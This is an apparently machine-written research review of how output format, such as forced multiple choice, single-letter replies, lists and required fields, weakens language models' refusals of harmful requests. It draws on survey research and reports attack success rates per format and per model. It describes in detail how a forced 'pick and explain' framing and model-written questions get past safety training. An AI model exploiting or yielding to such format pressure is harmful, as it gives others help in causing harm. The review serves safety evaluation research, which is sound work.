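# How requested output format shifts a model's willingness to disclose harmful detail

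## Refusals, output formats and how a format effect is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request. The companies that build these models train them to refuse some requests, chiefly those whose answers could help someone do harm. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to give what the user asked for. Many requests also specify an output format, which is the form the answer should take, such as a paragraph, a list, a single letter or a record that other software can read. The output format often affects whether a model refuses, even though the danger of an answer lies in its content. A format effect is the change in refusal, or in how much the model discloses, when only the output format changes.

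The format effect also appears with political opinions, where the answers aren't dangerous. In January 2024, for *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 statements of an online political questionnaire. Each request asked for the model's opinion and listed four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. With no instruction on how to reply, one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose an answer for only one of the 62 statements. The researchers then kept the statements and options the same but added an instruction to reply only with the label of an option. Under this and three more forceful versions of the instruction, the GPT-3.5 models chose an answer at least 80.6% of the time. Two versions of GPT-4 still declined almost every time, so the effect doesn't occur in every model.

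The GPT-3.5 replies that chose no option were probably not flat refusals. The researchers read 100 such replies from across the ten models. In 95% of them the model said it could not hold an opinion, in 63% it set out arguments for both sides, and in only 6% it refused to answer at all. A one-letter reply has no room for a disclaimer, arguments or an explicit refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, which tested two small models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, almost always gave a letter when the request demanded one, even on questions it refused most of the time in open form.

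### Where refusals come from, and why disclosure has degrees

Safety training usually runs in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. For years, this training mostly taught models either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how brittle the result was at OpenAI, whose o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a more sinister-sounding version that asked for exactly the same information.

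OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. The fine-tuning examples now show three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that points to something constructive. The reinforcement stage then gives each response a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A severe violation has *s* = 0, so its reward is zero however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but has a low *h*, so its reward is low. A refusal that gives reasons and offers a safe alternative can get a high reward, because *h* counts indirect help as well as direct answers. Training of this kind pushes models towards responses between refusal and full compliance.

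A yes-or-no score misses responses that fall between refusal and full compliance. Disclosure means giving the substance of what the user asked for, and a scale with four grades is more useful: nothing, a safer alternative, part of the substance, and all of it. A safer alternative still counts as a refusal of the original request, but it gives the user more than an apology does. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also separates alternatives that the model only offers from those it carries out immediately. It grades what a response delivers and ignores any stated refusal, because models sometimes say they won't answer and then do. Across 16 models and 200 harmful prompts, it found full compliance in 17% of cases and partial compliance in 4%, so the overall compliance rate is 21% if partial answers count and 17% if they don't.

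Unsafe answers also differ in severity. When Yuan and colleagues graded unsafe responses to biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A format could make responses more or less harmful without changing the refusal rate.

### Three layers behind one refusal rate

A user who gets no answer cannot always tell why. An input classifier, a separate program that inspects the request, may have blocked it before or while the model replied. The model may have written a refusal itself, or an output filter may have withheld text the model had already produced. A reported refusal rate can mix all three, although only the written refusal comes from the model.

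The best figures on the split come from a September 2026 study of whether models give way to a small request after refusing a larger one. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, first screened six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and logged each layer separately. On Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the input classifier blocked 794 prompts and the model wrote 790 refusals, so about half the refusals in a combined count would not reflect the model's own judgement. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that label them harmless. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks and 1,029 written refusals, the two Gemini models had 38 and 19 blocks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none. There were only four output-filter events, three on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one on Haiku 4.5.

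This matters for format effects because the classifier's input includes the format instruction. Asking for a list might make the model more likely to comply but the classifier less likely to allow the request, and a combined rate could then show no change.

### The main output formats

The formats in the experiments differ mainly in how much room they leave for declining.

- Open prose leaves the form to the model, which can answer, hedge or refuse in its own words.
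- Multiple choice prints candidate answers along with the question.
- A forced choice demands one of the given options and includes none for declining; a refusal option is the missing item, an answer within the format that lets the model decline.
- A single-letter format, the tightest kind of multiple choice, permits only the label of an option.
- A list asks for separate items, sometimes a set number of them.
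- Verse asks for the answer as a poem.
- A data format such as JSON arranges the answer as named fields with values, so that a program can read it.
- A schema is a machine-readable description of those fields and values, and a required field is a slot in it that must hold something; some providers enforce a schema through constrained decoding, software that lets the model produce only text that fits.
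- A tool call asks the model to fill in the details of a command for another program to run.

A request often specifies the output format in a few words. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, call these words a style pattern, which determines the form of the answer but not its subject. In "create a list of healthy snacks", the style pattern is "create a list of".

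### Attack success rate and the judge

Studies of harmful requests usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests whose responses a judge scores as harmful. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for set phrases or another language model. It takes the request and the response and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for not harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate counts goals, meaning the harmful requests, rather than individual attacks, and that researchers differ on how many attempts each goal gets. If a request has a 1% chance of a harmful answer on any one attempt, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 98% over 392 attempts, the number used in one study the paper examined. The rates for two formats can therefore be compared only if both formats get the same number of attempts.

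Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) judged responses carefully in *When Choices Become Risks*. They had GPT-4o score each response three times, with differently worded instructions each time. They accepted unanimous verdicts, and three of the researchers settled the rest. The paper also reports a stricter rate that counts only responses with executable steps, concrete procedures or information that substantially lowers the barrier to harm.

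Attack success and refusal rates need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model answers a harmful multiple-choice question with only the letter B. Chen and colleagues would not count this as a success, because they require the model to endorse an option in some way beyond giving its letter. Epifantsev and colleagues would not count it as a refusal, because they count one only when the model's most likely next word is something other than A, B, C or D. Both rules are defensible, but a refusal rate from one study isn't comparable to a success rate from the other.

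### What a clean test holds fixed

A test isolates the effect of format if it keeps the subject, the wording, the supplied information and the scoring the same in both versions of a request. The subject is easy to keep the same, but the other three tend to change when the format does.

Changing the requested format is hard to do without also changing the wording, because format instructions are part of the prompt's text. Xiao and colleagues built 2,134 pairs by removing the style pattern from existing harmful requests. In the snack example, this leaves "healthy snacks", which is no longer a request. The comparison is therefore between a request for a list and a bare topic, and the missing verb may explain some of any difference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Their prompts progress from open questions to forced choices, but the instructions also become stronger along the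 way and some require more elaboration, so they don't attribute their results to a single cause.

Multiple choice also gives the model information that an open question lacks, since the right answer is among the options and the model only has to select it. Epifantsev and colleagues removed the options to make their open versions, which meant rewording 394 of 1,273 biology questions. They then ran a tighter test that avoided both problems by keeping the question and options unchanged and adding only an instruction to reply with a bare letter. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused in open form, this instruction reduced the probability that its reply would begin with its usual refusal word from about 0.5 to about 0.05. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice left that probability between 0.34 and 0.52. This test isolates the effect of demanding a letter much better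 than the comparison with open questions does.

Scoring is the hardest to hold fixed, because a multiple-choice letter and a written paragraph seem to call for different methods. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that switching otherwise identical test items between multiple choice and open answers moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. A program extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice responses, while a language model judged the open answers. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to the whole measuring procedure and does not claim that the models themselves became safer or less safe. Researchers also disagree about which scoring rule is right.

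Settings that seem unrelated to format can also produce a false format effect. One is temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) took requests that seven models refused when always choosing the most likely word. At a temperature of 2.0, a high setting, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of them. Earlier conversation can also change the refusal rate. Jordan asked Opus 5 for mildly critical opinions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. It complied 29.3% of the time when the question came first, and 10.8% of the time after it had answered a neutral factual question on the same topic. A study that tested prose at the start of a conversation and lists in the middle of one could therefore find a large difference even if format had no effect.

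### A worked example

Suppose a researcher sends 200 harmful requests to a model twice, once asking for prose and once for a list, with everything else fixed. The model refuses 180 of the requests for prose and 150 of the requests for a list. Because each request appears in both formats, the researcher can also compare the model's two responses to each request.

| | Refuses as a list | Answers as a list | Total |
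|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in prose | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| Answers in prose | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The refusal rate falls from 90% to 75%, a net effect of 15 points. This difference comes entirely from the 42 requests whose outcome changed: (36 − 6) / 200 = 0.15. The other 158 had the same outcome in both formats, so they can't be used to tell which format makes refusal more likely. They may be very dangerous requests that the model refuses in any format, or mild ones that it always answers.

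If the format made no difference, a request that changed would be as likely to change one way as the other, and the 42 changes would split roughly 21 to 21. They split 36 to 6. McNemar's test measures how far a split departs from even. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the test to programming problems that a model solves under one set of instructions and fails under another, and gives the formula as (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c are the two counts of changed cases. Here that is (36 − 6)² / 42, or about 21.4. If the format made no difference, a value above 3.84 would arise less than one time in twenty, and a split at least as lopsided as 36 to 6 would arise about three times in a million.

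This number cannot be calculated from the totals alone. Refusal counts of 180 and 150 also fit a model that changed on 30 requests, all in the same direction, which gives a statistic of 30, or one that changed on 70, split 50 to 20, which gives 12.9. If a study publishes only its two refusal rates, readers cannot tell these cases apart.

Refusal researchers already use this paired design for other questions. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) pairs 100 prompts in English and Somali, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) pairs prompts with and without an opening that invokes legal authority, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) pairs prompts that differ in their cues about whether the model is being tested. The same statistics apply when the paired prompts differ in the output format they request.

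Some of the 42 changes would probably have happened without the change in format. Jordan sent previously refused prompts, excluding the openly harmful ones, unchanged to the same models four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts drew both refusals and answers. Such chance reversals happen in both directions, so they cannot create a lean towards one format, though they can obscure a real one. Sending the prose version twice would show how many to expect. A difference in wording between the two versions is a more serious problem, because it can push every request in the same direction, and McNemar's test cannot distinguish that push from a true effect of the list.

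## What survey research found about question format and disclosure

Survey researchers have long known that the format of a question affects what people disclose. They usually study this with a split-ballot experiment, in which randomly chosen groups answer different versions of the same question. The paired design that suits models would work badly with people, because they remember their first answer. Experiments on people suggest several ways an output format might change a model's refusals, though people and models withhold information for different reasons.

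### Sensitive questions and two ways to withhold

Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, call a question sensitive if people see it as an invasion of privacy or worry that a truthful answer could bring disapproval or other consequences, such as legal trouble. Tourangeau describes such questions as putting respondents in a conflict, because they generally want to cooperate by answering correctly but also want to avoid embarrassment or the attention of the law.

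People can withhold information from a survey through nonresponse, which means declining the whole survey or skipping a question, or through misreporting, which means giving a false answer. A skipped question leaves a visible gap in the data, but researchers can detect a false answer only with outside evidence. Tourangeau and Smith cite a comparison with clinic records suggesting that women in a large US survey reported fewer than half of their abortions. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite a meta-analysis in which 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their drug use. People also exaggerate things that make them look good. For example, early US election surveys overstated voter turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points.

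Misreporting depends heavily on the situation. Tourangeau and Yan (2007) concluded in their review, *Sensitive questions in surveys*, that people edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble from third parties. How much they edit depends on whether they have anything embarrassing to report and on the design of the survey. Because reluctance is not a fixed trait of the person, changing the question format can affect how much people disclose.

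Most format experiments have no outside records to check answers against, so researchers assume that people underreport embarrassing behaviour and treat the format that yields the most reports as the most accurate. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, warn that this reasoning works only if people do underreport the behaviour.

### Open and closed questions about amounts

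An open question leaves the respondent to supply the answer, while a closed question lists the possible answers. In a 1974 review, Sudman and Bradburn concluded that closed questions lower reports of threatening behaviour, perhaps because having to choose among alternatives makes a question feel more threatening. Blair and Sudman (1976), in *How to Ask Questions About Drinking and Sex*, tested this in 1,172 face-to-face interviews across the United States. They varied whether the questions were open or closed, had a long or short introduction, and used standard wording or a word the respondent had chosen. For the closed question about how often people got drunk, for instance, the interviewer handed over a card listing eight frequencies from "never" to "daily", while the open version had no card.

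Respondents reported much more drinking when questions were open. They reported an average of 230 cans of beer a year with open questions and 142 with closed ones. The averages were 77 and 47 for glasses of wine, and 135 and 100 for drinks of liquor. All three differences were statistically significant. Longer introductions also raised the averages, but among the drinks the difference was clear only for wine. Letting respondents choose the word had no significant effect. Reports of sexual activity were also somewhat higher with open questions, but those differences could have been due to chance.

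Blair and Sudman compared the drinking reports with tax records. US producers made 4,352 ounces of beer per person a year. Answers to the long, open question added up to 2,820 ounces per person, or 65% of that amount, and answers to the short, closed question to 1,320 ounces, or 30%. The comparison is rough, because production figures include beer drunk in places a household survey doesn't cover, such as military bases. But even the highest reports fell well short of production, so the open question probably brought people closer to the truth.

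The interviews also included yes-or-no questions about whether people had ever gambled, drunk alcohol or done other things. Changing the introduction or the wording moved these answers by less than seven percentage points. Blair and Sudman concluded that people first decide whether to admit a behaviour and then how much of it to report, and that format mainly affects the second decision. They could not test whether open questions change the first decision, because they could not make an open version of a yes-or-no question.

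A closed question can also lead people to report higher numbers, depending on which options it lists. Tourangeau and Smith asked 339 adults in and around Chicago how many sexual partners they had had. One group answered an open question, a second chose from low options (0 to "5 or more"), and a third chose from high options (0 to "100 or more"). Respondents who chose an option that covered a range then gave an exact number, so the averages below don't depend on the width of the categories.

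| Question format | Past year | Past five years | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, low options | 1.43 | 2.62 | 4.73 |
| Open | 1.65 | 3.12 | 7.20 |
| Closed, high options | 3.38 | 5.33 | 6.28 |

The differences for the past year and the past five years were statistically significant, but the lifetime difference was not. One explanation is that respondents assume the middle option is typical and adjust their answers towards it. An open question gives them no such clue to what the researcher considers normal. An experiment in another US survey used options between these two ranges and found no significant difference between open and closed questions, though the average over five years was higher with the closed version (3.1 partners, compared with 2.3).

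### Why closed questions sometimes raise sensitive answers

*Asking Survey Respondents about Reasons for Their Behavior* (Lau and McHenry, 2014) found that closed questions drew more embarrassing answers than open ones, which seems to contradict the drinking study. Interviewers asked 608 entrepreneurs in Addis Ababa why they did not advertise, switch suppliers or share storage with other businesses. For one group, the interviewer read out each possible reason and the respondent said yes or no. The other two groups answered an open question, one with follow-up prompts and one without, and the interviewer matched their answers to the same list.

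Some reasons were awkward to give, because fear of government inspections hinted at bribery and distrust of other businesses went against a local norm of community cohesion. Among people who did not advertise, 14% agreed that they feared inspections when the interviewer read out that reason in a closed question. When the question was open, 7% gave that reason with prompts and 9% without. With the closed question, 30% gave distrust as a reason for not sharing storage, compared with 10% and 14% with the open ones. These results are tentative, because only about 40 people in each group answered the storage question and neither difference quite reached the usual threshold for significance across all three groups. The reasons for not switching suppliers showed no significant differences.

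The two studies may differ because their closed questions asked people to do different things. Blair and Sudman's respondents had to place themselves on a scale, where a heavy drinker would have to choose an extreme category. Lau and McHenry's respondents only had to say yes to a reason already put into words. The researchers suggest that reading a reason aloud gives it tacit approval and spares the respondent from having to say it. A closed question could therefore discourage or encourage disclosure, depending on whether it makes an answer look extreme or acceptable. The partner-count experiment supports this, because changing only the range of the options moved the answers in both directions.

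Lau and McHenry acknowledge another possible explanation for the Ethiopian results, which is that some respondents may not have thought of a reason until they heard it. Reading the list aloud mostly raised the share of respondents who gave less common reasons, while the common answer that advertising is too expensive drew 51% with the closed question and 50% with each open one. But a reason may be uncommon in open answers because it is embarrassing or because it doesn't come to mind, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The researchers also had no outside record to show which reasons were true.

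### Answering every item on a list

A closed question can present a list of items in two ways. A check-all question asks people to mark every item that applies, and an item-by-item question asks for a yes or no on each one. Survey researchers call the second format "forced choice", although respondents can usually leave items blank.

People say yes to more items when they have to consider each one. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues ran 16 comparisons in three surveys of Washington State University students (*Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, 2006). The students marked an average of 4.1 items in the check-all format and said yes to 5.0 in the item-by-item format. Fifteen of the 16 differences were statistically significant. Most of the questions were harmless, such as which campus services students used and which sports they followed, so the effect doesn't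 depend on embarrassment.

The likely reason is that the check-all format lets people stop early. In the web surveys, students spent about two and a half times as long on the item-by-item questions, and the researchers doubt that the extra clicks explain all of the difference. Students who took longer than average on a check-all question marked 5.6 items, and the rest marked 3.7. The faster students also favoured items near the top of the list, which suggests they had not considered the later ones properly.

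The higher totals could also come from acquiescence, a tendency to say yes whatever the question. Smyth and colleagues tested this by adding a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two questions. If people had been saying yes just to be agreeable, some should have moved to the new option, but the share of yes answers did not fall. A later study, *Does “Yes or No” on the Telephone Mean the Same …* (Smyth, Christian and Dillman, 2008), found that item-by-item questions drew almost the same average number of yes answers by telephone (5.54) as on the web (5.50). Both versions drew more than the check-all format.

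The same difference appears with unpleasant experiences. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* describes a 2018 survey that asked 4,581 US adults about 12 such events, including bankruptcy and treatment for addiction. The share reporting each event was, on average, 8 percentage points higher in the item-by-item format than in the check-all format. In the item-by-item format, 52% said that a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, compared with 36% in the check-all format. Pew concluded that the item-by-item answers were more accurate, since people have little reason to claim a misfortune that never happened. That is plausible, but Pew did not check the answers against records.

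### Forced answering and the option to decline

Forced answering is an online survey setting that requires people to answer each question before moving on. It works with any question format, open or closed. Researchers use it to avoid missing data, but it can make people quit. Stieger, Reips and Voracek (2007), in *Forced-response in online surveys*, studied it in a web questionnaire at the University of Vienna. Of the respondents who had to answer every question, 64.1% dropped out, compared with 18.6% of those who could skip. The researchers attribute part of the effect to reactance, the urge to resist a perceived loss of freedom.

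*Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys* (Décieux, Mergener and colleagues, 2015) tested whether forced answering also produces false answers. The researchers surveyed 625 German students about relationships and sex, randomly assigning each to one of three conditions, and asked at the end how many questions the student had not answered honestly.

| | Free to skip | Forced answering | Forced answering with "prefer not to answer" |
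|---|---|---|---|
| Quit the survey | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Tried to skip a question | 36.1% | 39.0% | 16.9% |
| Admitted dishonest answers | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |

The differences in quitting were not statistically significant. However, only 80 of the 205 students under forced answering tried to skip a question, so the other 125 never discovered that they had to answer. Of those 80, 35% quit, compared with 9% of the students who met no such barrier. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the 80 had already shown that they disliked at least one question. Better evidence comes from a later experiment in *The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior* (Sischka, Décieux and colleagues, 2020), in which forced answering increased reactance and dropout and shortened people's answers to open questions.

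The evidence on false answers is weaker. Forced answering raised admitted dishonesty by only 3.6 points compared with letting students skip questions. Adding a "prefer not to answer" option to forced answering lowered admitted dishonesty by 11.3 points. These figures are self-reported and exclude students who quit before reaching the question about honesty. In other work, Decieux and Mergener (2017) estimated that reactance to forced answering raised the odds of dropping out by 13% and the odds of a false answer by only 4%.

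Studies disagree about whether forced answering makes people quit. Décieux and colleagues describe two that found no effect, one of which covered both the United States and Hong Kong. Both recruited from panels whose members earn rewards for completing surveys, which gives them a reason to answer questions they would rather skip. An experiment by de Leeuw and colleagues found that explicitly offering an option to decline produced more missing data and often made the answers less reliable. Letting people skip and then politely asking again produced the highest response rates.

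### The size and number of answer boxes

Even on an open question, the size of the answer box suggests how much people should write. Meitinger and Kunz (2024) compared one large box with several small ones in a web survey. People who saw several boxes gave more concise answers that mentioned more themes, and more varied ones. People apparently treat each box as a request for one more item. The number of boxes did not affect how relevant the answers were or how many people left the question blank.

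A single large box can instead discourage people from answering. In a web experiment with students, *The Influence of the Answer Box Size on Item Nonresponse* (Menold and Koerber) found that more people skipped a question with a large box than one with a small box. A short motivating text increased the number of answers for both sizes, but the large box still got fewer. In *A Comparison of Three Designs for List-style Open-ended Questions in Web Surveys*, Kunz and Meitinger (2022) found that follow-up questions drew longer answers and more themes than a fixed list, while a dynamic design produced the shortest answers. These experiments measured how much people wrote, so they don't show whether extra boxes would make anyone reveal something embarrassing.

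### Answering without an interviewer

People disclose more when they don't have to tell another person. Tourangeau and Smith also varied how their respondents answered. An interviewer read the questions aloud to one group, a second group read them alone on a laptop, and a third used a laptop that also played the questions through headphones. The share who admitted ever using marijuana was 44.8% with an interviewer, 58.0% on the silent laptop and 66.3% with headphones. For oral sex in the past five years, the shares were 51.5%, 64.6% and 75.3%. However, men tended to report fewer sexual partners on the silent laptop than to an interviewer, while women reported more. This fits the idea that both were adjusting their answers to make a good impression, although the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant on its own.

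The benefit seems to come from privacy, not the computer. Tourangeau and Smith describe an earlier study of 1,000 women in Chicago that varied the two separately. Using a computer had little effect by itself, but answering without an interviewer clearly increased reports, both on paper and on screen. Kalton and Schuman describe the randomised response technique, which provides some of this privacy even when an interviewer is present. A random device decides which of two questions the respondent answers, and the interviewer never learns which. In one study that checked answers against outside records, underreporting of drunk-driving charges was 35% with this technique, compared with an average of 48% with other methods.

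The evidence is less clear on whether an interviewer's presence changes the effect of question format. Schwarz and colleagues (1990), in *The impact of administration mode*, concluded that format effects are largely independent of how a survey is carried out, and the telephone and web results for item-by-item questions agree. In the partner-count experiment, however, the three question formats produced much more similar averages when an interviewer was present.

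### Five hypotheses about models

Each of these findings suggests a hypothesis about models that researchers can test by changing only the feature in question.

1. Removing the way to decline lowers refusal. People use a "prefer not to answer" option when they have one, and some of them answer when they don't. The prediction is that a model will refuse a harmful multiple-choice question less often if none of the options lets it decline. The hypothesis fails if the model refuses just as often by ignoring the format and writing a refusal in its own words.

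2. Requiring a complete answer lowers refusal or produces false content. Under forced answering, people can quit, give an honest answer or make something up. A model that has to fill every field should refuse less often than one that can leave fields empty, or else put more false or meaningless values in them. Equal refusal rates and equally accurate values under both conditions would count against this.

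3. Supplied options make harmful content easier to endorse than to volunteer. The Ethiopian entrepreneurs agreed to reasons that they rarely offered themselves. A model should therefore endorse harmful content that is already in the request more readily than it would write the same content unaided. If it refuses equally often in both cases, the hypothesis is wrong. A rise in disclosure would still need careful interpretation, because a multiple-choice question may also remove the way to decline, as in the first hypothesis.

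4. More slots draw out more items. Several small boxes got more themes out of people than one large box did, and item-by-item questions got more yes answers than checklists. Among harmful requests that a model answers, those with more slots should produce more distinct pieces of harmful content. The evidence would go against this if the model filled the extra slots with repetition or harmless material, or if it refused so much more often that total disclosure fell.

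5. Impersonal, machine-like formats lower reluctance. People admit more to a laptop than to an interviewer, so a model might refuse less when its answer is a data record than when it is a conversational reply. This hypothesis has the weakest support, since the surveys point to privacy and not to the machine. A lack of any difference between a data record and a conversational reply with the same number of slots and the same freedom to decline would count against it.

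A form with ten required fields leaves no way to decline, requires a complete answer, provides many slots and looks impersonal. If a model refuses less often with such a form than in open prose, the result fits four of these five hypotheses and doesn't show which is right.

### Limits of the analogy

The main difference is that people in surveys withhold facts about themselves because they fear embarrassment or punishment, whereas models are trained to withhold information that could help a user hurt someone else. Tacit approval or a private setting can make an admission less risky for a person, but neither makes dangerous information less dangerous. Survey researchers also usually want more disclosure, but a format that makes a model disclose more harmful information makes the model less safe.

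Respondents can also quit, and many do when a survey forces them to answer, so their later answers are missing. A model can't quit in the same way, because it normally returns some text to every request. It can write a refusal if the format leaves room for one, but constrained decoding may not. Pressure that makes a person quit might therefore make a model comply, break the format or invent an answer, and the survey results don't show which is likely.

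False answers from models also need a different interpretation from those of survey respondents. A person who underreports drinking usually has some idea of the true amount, although memory also fails. A model that gives a wrong technical answer may be withholding the right one, or it may not know it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask the model about the same facts in a setting where it has no reason to refuse.

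Finally, a model could behave as a hypothesis predicts for a reason that doesn't apply to people. If its safety training included many refusals written as paragraphs but few written as lists or data records, it might refuse less often in the rarer formats for that reason alone. An experiment that only counts refusals could not distinguish this from a response to the pressure of the format, so its results could support the hypothesis without showing that models share the human motive behind it.

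## Harmful requests posed as multiple-choice questions

Two of the five hypotheses apply to multiple-choice questions. One is that models refuse less often when they have no option to decline. The other is that models endorse harmful content supplied to them more readily than they volunteer it. Chen and colleagues reported the fullest test of either hypothesis in April 2026. They put the same harmful requests to 14 models in seven formats.

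### The seven formats

The researchers wrote 300 questions in Chinese that each ask how to do something harmful, with 60 in each of five categories: public disorder, deception and rule evasion, violence, property crime and fraud, and invasion of privacy. Every question has four options, all harmful, and no option to decline. The team then translated the set into English, and native speakers proofread it.

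The mildest format is the question alone. The second adds the four options, and the third also labels the item as a multiple-choice question. The other four add instructions one at a time: to pick an option, to explain the choice in detail, to describe the specific procedure, and to suggest a better method if there is one. The researchers ran one model, Qwen3-8B, with and without a written reasoning stage, for 15 settings in all. The table shows averages across these settings for the attack success rate and for a stricter rate designed to capture only concrete harmful content.

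| Format | Chinese | English | Chinese, strict | English, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 5.0% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Options listed | 9.2% | 12.5% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Labelled as multiple choice | 23.7% | 31.4% | 20.7% | 23.7% |
| Pick an option | 39.1% | 42.7% | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| Pick and explain | 56.3% | 55.9% | 53.4% | 51.7% |
| Also give the procedure | 35.0% | 50.8% | 33.4% | 47.6% |
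| Also suggest a better method | 32.6% | 46.8% | 31.6% | 44.1% |

### The rise

Listing the options without comment raised the average success rate by about 4 points in Chinese and 7 in English. Labelling the same text as a multiple-choice question raised it by another 15 points in Chinese and 19 in English. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because both versions contain the same question and options, and the label adds no new request.

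Chen and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice question changes the model's task by prompting it to compare the options, whereas an open question leaves it room to consider whether to respond at all. The effect of the label fits this account, although the experiment measures only what the models wrote, not how they arrived at it.

The averages hide very large differences between models.

| Model | Chinese: question alone | Pick and explain | Also give the procedure | English: question alone | Pick and explain | Also give the procedure |
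|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 31.0% | 11.3% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.7% | 65.7% | 20.3% | 1.7% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 72.3% | 49.0% | 1.3% | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3% | 78.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 70.0% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 82.7% | 56.3% | 3.7% | 74.3% | 71.0% |
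| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 94.0% | 87.7% | 46.0% | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 2.7% | 96.0% | 66.3% | 3.0% | 97.7% | 98.3% |

When models had to pick an option and explain it, GPT-5 was the most resistant, giving harmful answers to 5 of the 300 Chinese questions, and Qwen3-8B without reasoning was the least resistant, with 288. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the clearest example of how much a test in open prose can miss. It gave no harmful answers when asked the Chinese questions on their own, but 217 when it had to pick and explain. Mistral-7B, by contrast, already answered many of the open questions. All these models predate the leading ones of late 2026.

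The same format produced the highest rate in all five categories of harm. With that format, the rate was lowest for violence, at 48% in Chinese and 43% in English.

Reasoning gave Qwen3-8B little protection. In Chinese, it lowered the peak rate from 96.0% to 86.7%. In English, when the researchers only listed the options, the rate was higher with reasoning (55.7%) than without it (23.0%).

### Why refusal partly returns

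Asking for a specific procedure lowered the success rate by 21 points in Chinese and 5 in English. Also asking for a better method made little difference in Chinese and lowered the English rate by another 4 points. The results in the table therefore suggest that added demands don't always weaken refusal.

The difference probably arises because describing a procedure requires the model to write new instructions for doing harm, whereas it can pick and defend an option using what the asker has already written. A request for a procedure looks much more like the open questions that these models usually refuse. The difference can't be due to a lack of room to refuse, since a model that has to explain its choice already has space for a refusal.

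This account doesn't explain why the fall was so much larger in Chinese. On the same questions, Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 78.0% to 6.0% in Chinese but only from 70.0% to 49.7% in English. The translated instructions may be stronger or weaker than the English ones, or the models' safety training may differ between the languages. There are also exceptions, such as GPT-5-mini, whose rate rose from 6.3% to 19.0% in Chinese when the prompt also required the procedure.

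A lower success rate also doesn't guarantee less total harm, because the rate counts harmful answers without measuring how much each one discloses. One answer that sets out a procedure could be worse than several that only defend an option.

### Questions written by models

Chen and colleagues also had three models each write 300 Chinese questions with answer options, then tested those questions in the same seven formats. With these questions, the partial return of refusal almost disappeared.

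| Author of the questions | Question alone | Options listed | Pick and explain | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0% | 9.2% | 56.3% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.9% | 51.3% | 83.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 21.2% | 78.4% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 | 17.0% | 89.5% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

The rate was lower in the format with all the demands than at its peak, by 24 points on the human-written questions, 6 on those written by Gemini, 2 on Qwen's and less than 1 on GPT-5's. Even the most resistant models had high rates on GPT-5's questions when they had to pick an answer and explain it. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 5.7% on the human-written questions to 99.7% on those written by GPT-5, and GPT-5's own rate rose from 1.7% to 82.7%.

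The researchers think the stronger models wrote questions closer to the boundary of what a model will answer. The first column supports this, because models answered the model-written questions about three to four times as often even when given no options. Some requests in the study are mild. One successful attack on GPT-5 asked how to get out of providing a promised incentive, and the model recommended not replying.

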